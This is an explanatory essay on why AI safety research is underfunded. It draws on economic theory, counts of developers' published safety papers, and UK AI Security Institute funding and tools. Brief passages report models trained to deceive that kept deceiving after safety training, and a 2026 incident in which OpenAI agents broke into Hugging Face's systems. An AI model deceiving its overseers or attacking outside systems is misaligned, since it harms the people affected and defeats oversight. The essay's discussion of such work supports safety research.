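# Market failures in AI safety research: work that does not pay and work that conflicts with developers' profits

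## Two reasons why valuable safety work goes undone

AI safety research is work to find, measure or reduce the harm that AI systems may do. It includes tests of finished products as well as laboratory science. Much of the knowledge it needs is held by developers, the companies that build advanced general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. These companies have to make money, and some safety work that would be worth its cost to the world is not worth it to the company that would have to do it. A shared test may cost a developer more than it earns back. A study that exposes a fault in a popular product may cost almost nothing to run but drive customers away. Outside funding can fairly easily solve the problem with the shared test, but it helps much less with the study.

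### Market failure, spillovers, externalities and public goods

A market failure occurs when people and firms, each buying and selling in their own interest, leave undone something worth more than it costs. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies that rent a chatbot from a model provider. The chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agencies' reputations. The provider could reduce the problem for all the agencies with a single fix. In Tsoy's mathematical model, the provider decides how much to spend on safety before it bargains with each agency over the access fee. Through the fee, it receives only part of what a safer chatbot is worth to the agencies, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

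A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to others who do not pay for it. If one developer finds that a certain way of training models teaches them to hide their mistakes, and publishes the finding, its rivals can drop the method without doing the research themselves. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), such spillovers raise society's return on research without raising the return to the firm that paid for it.

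Spillovers are one kind of externality, which is any cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. In AI, the costs get more attention than the benefits. For example, when someone uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a real person without their consent, the transaction is between the user and the company, but the victim bears the harm.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. A published set of test questions that shows how easily users can get a model to ignore its safeguards is close to a public good, because any developer can run it without using it up. Such goods are prone to free-riding, which means using a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, names free-riding on other people's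 safety spending as one reason why measures that everyone favours still do not happen.

The image-generator example comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the science with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report lists market failures among four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk. According to the report, companies have less reason to spend on safety when harm is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace, and much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. Competition makes this worse, because a firm that holds back a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious firm. Legal uncertainty makes it worse too. Model developers, application builders and users all share responsibility for AI, and nobody can yet say how well existing liability law, the law on who must pay for damage, will cope with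 this.

The evidence for this is weaker than people usually make it sound. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and relied on economic principles and studies of other industries. Tsoy has since added a theory of that investment, but it doesn't measure what developers spend. Economists have, however, had more than sixty years to look for flaws in the underlying economic theory.

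### Nelson and Arrow on research that firms cannot sell

Richard Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow followed with his own paper in 1962. Both were working with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

Nelson compared what society gains from a piece of basic research with what the firm that pays for it can collect. Basic research yields facts and theories that help other people invent things, often in fields where the firm sells nothing. A profit-seeking firm counts only its own share of the benefit, so it spends less than would be best for society. A firm with many product lines misses less of the benefit, because an unexpected result is more likely to be useful for something it sells. Nelson also pointed to the long wait before basic research pays off and to firms' dislike of risk.

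The firm cannot sell what it has learned to everyone who would benefit. Economists still use the explanation that Arrow (1962) gave in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Information costs a great deal to produce but very little to copy, so the first buyer can pass it on and destroy the seller's market. Buyers also cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Patents help only in part, because using an idea tends to reveal it and staff take ideas with them when they change employers. Arrow imagined a laboratory that discovers that some metal resists high heat. To reward the laboratory in full, a patent system would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for that reason, every inventor whom the result prompts to test related metals, and everyone who profits from those inventors' discoveries, which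 no workable system could do.

Arrow also argued that if a firm does manage to keep its finding to itself or charge for it, fewer people use the finding than should, since one more user would cost society next to nothing. A private market can therefore reward research or spread its results widely, but it cannot do both fully. Arrow concluded that a free-enterprise economy will underinvest in research because research is risky, because the firm can capture only some of the value, and because a discovery costs the same to make whether one person uses it or a million do. He expected the underinvestment to be greatest in basic research, which is used mainly as an input to more research. He thought governments or other bodies not guided by profit and loss would have to pay for such research, and he acknowledged that this leaves the hard problems of how much to spend and how to get value for the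 money.

Both men later drew criticism, some of it from Nelson himself. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of what he had written but corrected one assumption, noting that the courts have allowed patents on a good deal of basic science and that some patent holders have used them to shut out competing researchers. He had also come to doubt explanations of universities and public laboratories as responses to market failure. They have their own history and ways of working, and market failure explains little about what they do well. The presumption of underinvestment has still survived. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, considers several serious theoretical objections to public research funding and finds that the empirical record still supports the presumption.

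AI safety research fits the argument closely. A study of how models come to deceive their users is mostly an input to other people's safety work, which is the kind of output that Arrow thought least likely to find a reward. Safety research also loses value at two points where Arrow's metal loses it at one. Even a developer that could somehow bill every rival for a finding would still collect nothing from the members of the public who escape harm because of it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reaches a similar diagnosis of the industry: developers supply too little safety research because its costs are fixed and come early, while a considerable part of the benefit goes elsewhere. (Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which did not pay for the article but has an interest in its subject.)

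### A developer's decision in four numbers

Nelson's argument, and most of Arrow's, is about research that earns a firm too little. Neither argument covers research whose results the firm would rather not have. Four quantities are enough to distinguish these two problems.

Suppose that a safety project costs *c* to carry out. It brings the developer a gain *g*, perhaps in fewer complaints or a better reputation. It also costs the developer lost profit *l*, perhaps because customers leave when they hear about a fault. Other people get a benefit *b*. The developer goes ahead only if

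*g* − *l* > *c*

This condition omits the benefit to others. The project is worthwhile for society whenever *g* + *b* is greater than *c* plus the part of *l* that is a loss to society and not just to the developer.

Here are two invented projects, with amounts in millions of dollars. One is a safeguard test that the whole industry could use. The other is a study of whether a popular chatbot feature harms some users, together with the changes that a finding of harm would force.

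| | Shared test | Study of a popular feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (*c*) | 10 | 1 |
| Gain to the developer (*g*) | 4 | 4 |
| Lost profit (*l*) | 0 | 50 |
| Benefit to others (*b*) | 30 | 100 |
| Developer's net result (*g* − *l* − *c*) | −6 | −47 |
| Society's net result, with all of *l* counted as a loss | 24 | 53 |
| Payment needed to change the decision | just over 6 | just over 47 |

The shared test is unremunerated work, meaning that it is worth more to society than it costs, but worth less to whoever would do it than it costs them. The developer does not object to the test, but running it would cost the developer 10 and bring it only 4. A grant of just over 6 would make the test worth running, for a net gain to society of 24.

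Developers might close the gap without outside money by sharing the cost, but each gains more if the others pay. Suppose five developers would each gain 4 from the same test, which costs 10. Together they would gain 20, and if they split the bill, each would pay 2 and come out 2 ahead. But a developer that lets the other four pay comes out 4 ahead. If all five reason this way, nobody builds the test.

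The study of the popular feature is conflicting work, meaning safety work whose findings or fixes would lower the developer's profit, so that the developer would avoid it even if it were free. If a foundation offered to cover the study's whole cost of 1, the developer would still decline, because it would gain 4 and lose 50 in profit. Changing the decision would take a total payment of more than 47, which is 47 times the cost of the work.

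Such a payment would be hard to set. Only the developer has a good idea of *l*, and it would have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Even the developer is guessing before the study begins, because the lost profit depends on what the study finds. A figure of 50 might represent a 50% chance of finding a fault that costs 100 to admit and fix. Some of that cost may come from simply knowing about the fault, since a company that knows of a harm is in a worse position in court and in the press than one that never looked. Strategic ignorance, choosing not to investigate a risk because knowing about it would be costly, can then be more profitable than investigating. The rest of the cost comes from fixing the fault, and it grows if rivals leave the same fault in their own products.

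Arrow came close to this second problem in a passage on monopoly. He asked how much a firm that already dominates its market would pay for an invention that cuts its costs. Suppose its profit is 10 before the invention and 50 after. The invention is worth 40 to the firm, because it gives up the old 10 to get the new 50. An outside inventor with no business to protect, who could license the same invention to a competitive industry, might collect the full 50. Existing profits, Arrow wrote, act as "a strong disincentive to further innovation". The old profit of 10 in his example corresponds to *l* in the study of the feature. But Arrow's monopolist still gains by inventing, though less than the outside inventor would, whereas a developer that does conflicting work ends up poorer than if it had done nothing.

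### When lost profit is a loss to society

In the example, the study leaves the world 53 million dollars better off (4 + 100 − 1 − 50) even if all 50 million dollars of the developer's lost profit, *l*, counts as a loss to society. A developer who objected that the study destroys too much value would therefore be wrong in this case.

Usually only part of *l* should be counted, the part that comes from losing something useful. Suppose the fix makes the chatbot slower, or makes it refuse harmless medical questions, and some customers stop using it without finding a replacement. They valued the service at more than it cost to run, and that value is lost. These customers may lose more than the developer does, and their losses have to be subtracted from *b*.

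If the same customers move to a rival whose product is as good and as cheap to run, the rival gains the profit that the developer loses, and society as a whole is no poorer. Much the same is true of a customer who bought the product only because nobody had disclosed the fault. The customer now keeps the money, and the developer loses a sale that it would never have made to an informed buyer. If all of *l* consists of such losses, the study leaves society better off by 103. But if the rival's product has the same fault and nobody has looked for it, the users who switch are no safer, and *b* is smaller.

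What a government or donor should do depends on whether *l* is a real loss or a transfer to rivals. If all of *l* is a real loss, the study is worth doing only when *b* exceeds 47, which is also the payment the developer would need. Those who benefit would then gain enough to compensate the developer, if someone could organize them and collect the money. Suppose instead that all of *l* goes to rivals and that *b*, the benefit to others, is 20 rather than 100. The study still has a net benefit of 23, but the public would have to pay more than 47 to get a benefit of 20, and no sensible public body would agree to that. Requiring the developer to do the study would get the benefit without the payment.

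### Projects with both problems, and projects with neither

A single project can be both unremunerated and conflicting. If the shared test also made the developer's current model look bad, at a cost of 5 in lost sales, the developer would refuse even a grant that covered the test's full cost of 10, because its gain of 4 is less than the lost sales. The grant would have to be more than 11. If the lost sales were only 3, the developer would accept a fully funded test, and a grant of a little over 9 would be enough. Any conflict raises the grant a project needs, and when the conflict costs the developer more than it gains, covering the project's full cost is no longer enough.

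Much safety work has neither problem, because it pays. A developer that can spend 2 to stop its model giving customers wrong answers, and so keep 9 in business it would otherwise lose, already has a reason to do it. Trout finds that market pressure is strongest where a faulty product hurts its buyers and weakest for catastrophes that strike outsiders. Similarly, in Tsoy's economic model of ordinary faults, competition among the firms that build on an AI model generally pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes the product less useful. That assumption removes one of the main sources of *l*, so the model can describe work that pays and work that pays too little, but is of almost no use for studying fixes that customers dislike.

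People disagree about how much of their current safety work developers would do for commercial reasons alone. A forum post, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, treats company spending against the gravest risks as largely a side effect of commercial incentives, but allows that some of it may not be. This matters to funders because a grant for work that is profitable for developers has no additionality, the economists' term for how far funding produces work that would not otherwise be done. Such a grant may even lead the developer to spend less of its own money, which economists call crowding out.

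### The main remedies

Each of the usual remedies changes a different part of the developer's calculation. A grant from a government or a donor covers some or all of *c*. Joint funding divides *c* among several developers that would each gain from the result, provided that they can stop one another from free-riding. Outside evaluation gives the work to an independent evaluator, a body that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices and has no sales of its own to lose. For such a body, the study of the popular feature is only work that does not pay, and a grant of 1 would fund it, though the developer still has 50 at stake and may control access to the product. Rules require the work and penalize developers that don't do it; in the example, the penalty would have to exceed 47 to change the developer's mind. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise safety spending, but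 that strict ones cut profits and might slow the use of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, so avoiding harm adds to its own gain, as long as the victims can prove where the harm came from and the company can afford to pay.

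## The safety research that developers publish

Developers already do some safety research without a subsidy or legal requirement, and they make part of it freely available. A government or donor that wants to add to this work needs to know what it consists of. Published papers are the easiest part for outsiders to see.

### Eighty papers from three developers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on how to build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. They put each paper into the category that fitted it best and made tentative forecasts for the next few years.

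| Category | Aim | Papers | Share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to assess the answers | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Interpretability | Translate the numbers inside a model into concepts that people understand | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
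| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce any tendency of models to gather power or resources | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Honesty | Make models report accurately what they have learned and how they reason | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Find new kinds of AI that are safe by construction | 2 | 3% | Still neglected |
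| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build a model with a known fault, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it | 1 | 1% | Still neglected |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems that interact with one another | 0 | 0% | Still neglected |
| Control | Limit the harm from a model that may be working against its developer | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

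Delaney and colleagues looked at three incentives that might explain this pattern. Safety research can improve a developer's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

Research on human feedback does all three. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to insult anyone or explain how to commit a crime, and much better at working out what a user wants. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, but the developer's gain now easily exceeds the cost. Even within this research, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that pay off soon over ones like debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person picks the winner.

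Developers have weaker incentives to work on interpretability. Customers hardly notice it, although good papers impress the engineers a developer wants to hire, and a company that understands its models better may build better ones. Progress could also hurt developers commercially by encouraging governments to require explanations of AI systems' decisions. Anthropic wrote well over half of the papers in this category, so the total may reflect one company's values and history more than market incentives.

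The three areas that Delaney and colleagues expected to stay neglected are unattractive to developers for different reasons. Model organisms of misalignment are named after the mice that biologists study in place of people. In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained models to deceive, and the models generally kept deceiving after standard safety training. Such a result wins a developer few customers. It may lead to alarming headlines and new regulation, and if an accident follows, a court may find the developer negligent because it knew of the danger. Research on model organisms therefore conflicts with developers' profits.

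Safety by design is closer to the basic research that Nelson described. It takes years to pay off, if it ever does, and the first systems it produces may be less capable than ordinary ones. Others can still fund work that developers neglect, and a British government agency had already put £59 million into one version of safety by design, which aims to prove mathematically that a system's risk is below a set limit.

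Each developer has little to gain from research on multi-agent safety, because when systems from several developers interact and something goes wrong, it is hard to tell who is at fault. The research might also require rivals to test their systems together, which raises worries about trade secrets and competition law.

### How the forecast has held up

Little evidence exists on whether these three areas have stayed neglected. Some comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which covers papers up to March 2025, eight months beyond the earlier count. Strauss and colleagues noted that the companies had published little on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. This fits the forecast for multi-agent safety. The study provides no evidence on the other two areas because it sorts papers into different categories.

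The incentives have also changed since then. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Delaney and colleagues had expected developers to neglect multi-agent risks partly because responsibility would be unclear, but these agents all belonged to OpenAI, which traced the attack to them itself. Developers now have a clear commercial reason to study how large numbers of their own agents behave together, but still have much less reason to study how their agents behave with a competitor's.

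Testing the forecast fairly would require sorting the papers published since August 2024 into the same eleven categories. It would also require looking at Anthropic separately, because its researchers pioneered model organisms and Delaney and colleagues thought the company might continue that work against its commercial interest. Without such a count, the forecast is only a reasonable inference from incentives.

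### Why so few papers study products in use

Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from five companies and six American universities. The companies were the three that Delaney and colleagues studied, plus Meta and Microsoft. Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. Such research made up a larger share of the companies' papers (about 16%) than of the universities' (12%), but the companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release.

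Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks of AI products, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "addictive". Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. (These figures represent 67 of 1,527 papers and 217 of 3,578, after Strauss and colleagues had divided the credit for joint papers according to where the authors worked.)

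They attribute the neglect partly to commercial incentives. But universities, which have no product to protect, publish only slightly more on these topics than companies do, so commercial incentives are probably not the main explanation.

Universities, by contrast, lack the data. Companies hold the records of users' conversations with the models, the accident reports and the results of internal tests. Outsiders mostly have to work with incidents that reach the press and a few collections of old conversations. The two figures can therefore be low for different reasons, because universities may be unable to do the research while companies may be unwilling to publish it. If so, the gap of two percentage points doesn't measure the effect of commercial motives. To measure that, someone would have to give university researchers the companies' data and see how much more they published.

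Strauss and colleagues also blame a research culture in which people worry more about future catastrophes than about present products. They think this culture spread from the companies to the universities, which would lower both figures too.

The individual topics are more informative than the totals. The next table converts the counts by Strauss and colleagues into papers per thousand.

| Topic | Companies | Universities |
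|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Influence on behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 5 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies devote twice as large a share of their output to accuracy as universities do, and a third as large a share to misinformation. An economist would expect this, since paying customers complain about wrong answers, while the people harmed by misinformation are often not customers. The difference in research on medicine is harder to explain by profit, but the fact that universities have medical schools and hospitals may be enough to explain it.

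Companies and universities devote about the same share of their papers to flattery, persuasion and addictive features, even though this is where one would most expect companies to hold back, because the harm can come from something that keeps users coming back. With only 6 company papers and 16 university papers, two or three more on either side would change the comparison. None of the papers from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or the relationships that people form with them.

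All these figures depend on a keyword search, and a paper that mentions hospitals may not be about safety. Strauss and colleagues classed only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety and reliability research. The true shares of work on high-stakes harms may well be lower than 4% and 6%, but they could also be higher if papers described the same risks in words that were not on the list.

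### What a count of papers misses

One paper may report a week's work and another a year's, so the number of papers is a poor measure of how much a developer spends on safety research, and an even worse measure of whether it uses the results. For example, Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, though AI products rely on filters as well as training.

Developers also leave research unpublished, sometimes for good reasons. Describing how a model resists attack can help attackers, so Delaney and colleagues suspected that robustness was less neglected than the number of papers suggested. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and a company may not want to share it with competitors. Strauss and colleagues found that publication fell between 2023 and 2024 at several of the institutions they studied, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite press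 reports that the company had held back research to keep its lead. Developers also keep some results private because they are unwelcome, as Meta has been accused of doing with its studies of harm to its users.

Delaney and colleagues searched titles for particular words and counted only work that appeared on a developer's website or had a first author who worked for a developer. These rules excluded *Melting Pot*, a set of tests from DeepMind for cooperation among AI systems, and other relevant work by the company's staff. The zero for multi-agent safety therefore means that no paper met the criteria, even though DeepMind had a whole team working on how AI systems interact.

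### How customers pay for safety in Tsoy's model

Counts of papers can't show how much a company would spend on safety if it cared only about profit. Tsoy approaches that question with mathematics. The model has one provider, such as OpenAI, and several competing firms that build on its AI, such as the travel agencies whose chatbot gives bad legal advice. It has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its AI.
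2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Only the firms bear the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or fines. More safety training makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the one before. In a simple case, doubling the training halves the avoidable part of the cost. Let *p* be the provider's training, measured by how much it helps a firm, and *k* the firm's own training. The firm's loss from avoidable accidents is then

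*H* / (*k* + *p*)

where *H* depends on how costly accidents are and how much the firm's profit suffers when its costs rise. If a unit of training costs the firm *r*, the firm keeps adding training until the next unit would save less than *r*. It reaches that point when

*k* + *p* = √(*H* / *r*)

Suppose that *H* is 40,000 and *r* is 4. Each firm then wants a total of 100 units. If the provider supplies 30, the firm adds 70. If the provider supplies 60, the firm adds 40, and the chatbot is as safe as before. The provider's training makes the chatbot safer only once it exceeds 100 units, when the firm adds none of its own.

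The provider's extra 30 units are still worth having, because they save each firm 120, or 1,200 across ten firms. The provider can recover some of this through higher fees, since the firms will pay more for an AI that needs less work. Suppose bargaining gives it half, or 600, and the extra training would cost 900. The provider will refuse to do the training, although the industry as a whole would be 300 better off. In this example the refusal wastes money without making anyone less safe, because each firm does for itself what the provider could have done once for all of them. Above 100 units, the provider's inability to collect the full benefit may leave the product less safe than the firms would collectively be willing to pay for.

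A charge for every use discourages firms from using the AI, and Tsoy finds that the provider earns more and invests more in safety when it charges a flat subscription instead. If a law moved liability for a given amount of damage from the firms to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to match and the amount of safety training would stay the same.

Tsoy's model explains why developers work hard on accuracy and ordinary good behaviour, which matter to the businesses that pay them. The model leaves out catastrophes, and firms in it have no reason to prevent harm that neither damages their reputation nor leads to fines.

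### When outside money replaces a company's own

Suppose that, in the example above, a charitable foundation replaces the provider and pays for 30 units of safety training for every firm. Each firm cuts its own training by 30 units, so total safety stays at 100 and the firms keep the savings. This is complete crowding out, and the grant has no additionality even though it paid for real training.

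Some people make the same argument about grants for research that developers need. They think donors should be especially wary of projects that a developer would probably have finished by itself within a few months.

The amount of crowding out depends on the form of the support. A gift of a fixed amount of work replaces what the firm was already doing, whereas a subsidy for each additional unit gives it a reason to do more. If the foundation pays three-quarters of the cost of each unit of training, the price to the firm falls from 4 to 1 and the total the firm wants rises from 100 to 200. The subsidy must also go to the right company. Tsoy finds that while the firms are still adding their own training, a subsidy to them raises total safety and a subsidy to the provider does not. Once the firms have stopped, a subsidy to the provider raises total safety and a subsidy to the firms does not.

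Crowding out also requires that the developer would have done the same work without the grant. Until recently developers had little commercial reason to study the gravest risks, so donors who paid for such research probably displaced little company spending. That has been changing, and the Hugging Face attack gave companies a stronger reason to invest in keeping their agents under control. Companies may also fund some research because their staff and leaders believe in it, and that spending need not fall when the commercial reason disappears. A developer that does the work itself may keep the results private, whereas a grant can require publication, which lets competitors that would have done nothing use the results too.

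Delaney and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to support safety evaluations however much companies already spend on them. Developers have good reasons to test their models, but they also have a reason to write tests that their models will pass. Outside specialists whom the developers pay may be tempted to make the tests easy too, because a demanding tester risks losing the work. Grants from governments and philanthropists add a check on the companies' own tests that the companies can't buy for themselves.

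Some people worried about catastrophe take the crowding-out argument further. Visible accidents alarm companies, the public and governments, and so lead to more safety spending and perhaps to laws. Research that prevents small accidents might therefore reduce the pressure to fund work that prevents large ones. This is a weak reason to withhold a known fix. People would certainly be harmed in the small accidents, while the political response may be late or badly designed, and if the first serious accident is a catastrophe, the warning comes too late. The argument does give donors some reason to prefer work that hardly affects today's products, such as long-shot research or ways of checking that countries keep to a treaty on AI.

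### Safety as a product

Some safety work needs neither a grant nor a law, because companies will pay for it. A travel agency, for example, might buy software from a specialist company to block legal advice from its chatbot before a customer sees it. Advocates of safety start-ups think that much more of the field could work this way. Managers who don't read research papers can still compare the price of a tool with the cost of the accidents it prevents. A company also learns fairly quickly from its sales whether its tool solves a real problem, while a researcher on a grant can spend years without finding out. Investors have far more money than the charities that support AI safety, and governments can more easily require a safeguard that companies can already buy.

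If a safety product can make money, someone else may build it anyway, so the founder of a safety start-up, like a donor, has to ask whether the work would happen without them. The usual answer is that markets can be slow to fill obvious gaps. Businesses had taken payments online since the 1990s, but Stripe, which made it simple for programmers to add payments to a website, was not founded until 2010. Because AI is changing so fast, getting a safeguard even six months sooner may be worthwhile.

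Critics fear that such companies will drift towards whatever sells. They point to Anthropic, which set out to make AI safer and now competes to build the most capable models. A company that sells its methods also has a reason to keep them secret, which recreates Arrow's problem that too few people can use useful knowledge. And a safeguard that works may encourage its buyer to take more risks. Delaney and colleagues thought that research on control appealed to developers commercially mainly because it might let them release models they do not fully trust.

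The market for safety products also depends on who suffers the harm. The travel agencies that rent a developer's AI could jointly pay for a test that the developer would rather avoid, but nobody has a similar reason to pay to protect third parties.

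## Public money for shared research at the UK AI Security Institute

Governments can pay to protect people who are not customers of any AI developer. Britain does so partly through the AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests developers' models, gives away software and makes grants to outside scientists. The software and the grants are clear examples of work that does not pay, because many people benefit from them and they cost developers little or nothing in lost sales. The tests are a mixed case, because a developer gains from learning about a fault privately but may lose customers if the public learns about it too.

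### The institute's staff and budget

Rishi Sunak created the institute in 2023, when he was prime minister, and called it the AI Safety Institute. He said in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until a new prime minister abolished that department in July 2026. In its last annual report, DSIT (2026) said the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had agreements with the major developers for access to them.

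DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations". This flat budget would buy less each year as prices rose, while DSIT expected its total research spending to grow faster than prices. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million. If the institute spends that evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its yearly budget will rise to £100 million.

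### Inspect, a shared tool for testing models

Inspect is free software for testing AI models of the kind that power chatbots. The institute released it in 2024 under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use and adapt it. A test in Inspect has three main parts. Suppose that one of the travel agencies from Tsoy's example wants to know how often its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelled bookings:

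1. The *dataset* holds the questions, perhaps 200 of them from real customers, each with a correct answer.
2. The *solver* puts each question to the chatbot. It can add instructions, continue the conversation over several turns or let the chatbot use tools, such as a search of the airline's terms.
3. The *scorer* marks the replies. It can look for an exact answer or ask a second AI model to compare the reply with the correct one.

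The agency can then run the same test, unchanged, on a rival developer's model. According to the AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide, other people can extend the software with their own packages, for example to add new ways of scoring. A companion collection called Inspect Evals contains most of the tests whose results leading developers commonly publish. The institute presented the collection as a first step towards fixing the lack of shared measurement standards among organisations that test AI.

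One user of Inspect is Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive people. It had already written its own software and run tens of thousands of test items through it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that the organisation switched to Inspect for all new tests after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating others' work. DSIT's annual report calls Inspect an international reference point for testing AI, though the department has an interest in praising its own software.

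Developers also need software like this and can afford to write it, but each has reason to write only what it needs itself. Suppose 20 organisations would each spend $2 million on a private version. A version good enough for everyone would cost $10 million, because it has to work with every developer's models and someone has to write manuals and fix other users' problems. Separate versions would cost $40 million in total, so the shared one would save $30 million, but no single organisation will spend $10 million to save itself $2 million.

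A developer might still give away software it had written for itself, since copies cost almost nothing. It would have much less reason to keep improving the software for outsiders, especially when a rival's new model required changes to it. Rivals might also hesitate to depend on a competitor for something as sensitive as safety tests, a problem that a public body with no model to sell avoids. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, hoped that Inspect would become a building block for research organisations, universities and other governments' institutes, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*.

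It is harder to say how much testing Inspect has added. Apollo would have kept testing models without it, so there the public money saved effort and made results easier to compare. Inspect probably adds more testing at a small university group that could not have written such software. The institute has since published a guide to its wider testing methods. The equipment behind those methods took two years to build, and the institute thinks sharing it will make it easier for others to take up testing.

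### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project pays outside scientists to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The institute announced the programme in summer 2025. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, and Microsoft and others also supported the programme.

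That month the institute awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions, which means that about one in thirteen succeeded. Griffin treats the whole £27 million as already awarded, but the government described it as the total available, with a second round due to open in the summer. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. (The institute also has a £5 million Challenge Fund, which Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes as offering up to £200,000 a project for research on threats to national security, such as the misuse of AI.)

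The funded projects draw on mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computing. One is the "Scientist AI" of LawZero, a non-profit laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero hopes to build an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. This is a form of safety by design, one of the areas that Delaney and colleagues expected developers to neglect.

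A developer that pays for research, as OpenAI has here, might steer it away from awkward subjects. The institute oversees the selection of projects, and a charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grants. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports OpenAI's assurance that its money increases the number of projects without influencing which ones are chosen. This arrangement is safer than letting the developer pick the researchers. The institute would still have some reason to keep OpenAI content if it wanted another contribution, although four-fifths of the money came from elsewhere.

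In October 2026 the first grants were eight months old, too new to judge by their results. This is especially true in mathematics, where a useful theorem may take years to find and longer to apply. A better early test is whether the institute chose work that needed its money.

### How a funder should choose

Even a very valuable project can be a poor use of a grant, because someone else may be about to do it or the researchers may find that they can't do it without a developer's help. A funder can allow for both risks by multiplying three numbers: the benefit if the project succeeds, the chance that nobody else would soon do the work, and the chance that the researchers can finish it. The following invented projects would each cost £1 million.

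| Project | Benefit if it succeeds (£ million) | Chance that nobody else would do it | Chance of finishing it | Expected extra benefit (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce factual errors in a popular chatbot | 20 | 10% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Work out a mathematical theory of how to check an AI's work | 10 | 80% | 50% | 4.0 |
| Find out how a popular chatbot affects its users | 40 | 90% | 5% | 1.8 |

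The mathematical theory is the best use of the grant, even though it has the smallest benefit. A grant to reduce errors would mostly replace developers' own spending, unless the developers would have kept the results private. The study of users would have the largest benefit, but the researchers are unlikely to get the conversation records they need. If the developer handed over the records and the chance of finishing rose to 50%, the expected benefit would rise from £1.8 million to £18 million. When research depends on a developer, a government may therefore achieve more by obtaining access than by offering larger grants.

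By these standards, the Alignment Project's choice of subjects looks sensible. A mathematician does not need permission from Anthropic or Google to study how one AI might check another. A developer under pressure to release its next product has little reason to pay for that research. Any overlap with developers' own work is likely to be in practical research on training methods, where they already publish a great deal.

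### What university researchers lack

Strauss and colleagues found that universities lack the records that developers hold. University researchers are also short of computing power, access to models, and time.

Computing power is the easiest of these for a funder to supply. Experiments on large AI models need many specialised chips, and a university group that cannot afford them has to use smaller models, which may behave differently. The Alignment Project can offer time on rented computers as well as money. The AI Security Institute says this makes possible experiments "beyond typical academic reach". The Institute's own alignment researchers can also help grantees plan their work.

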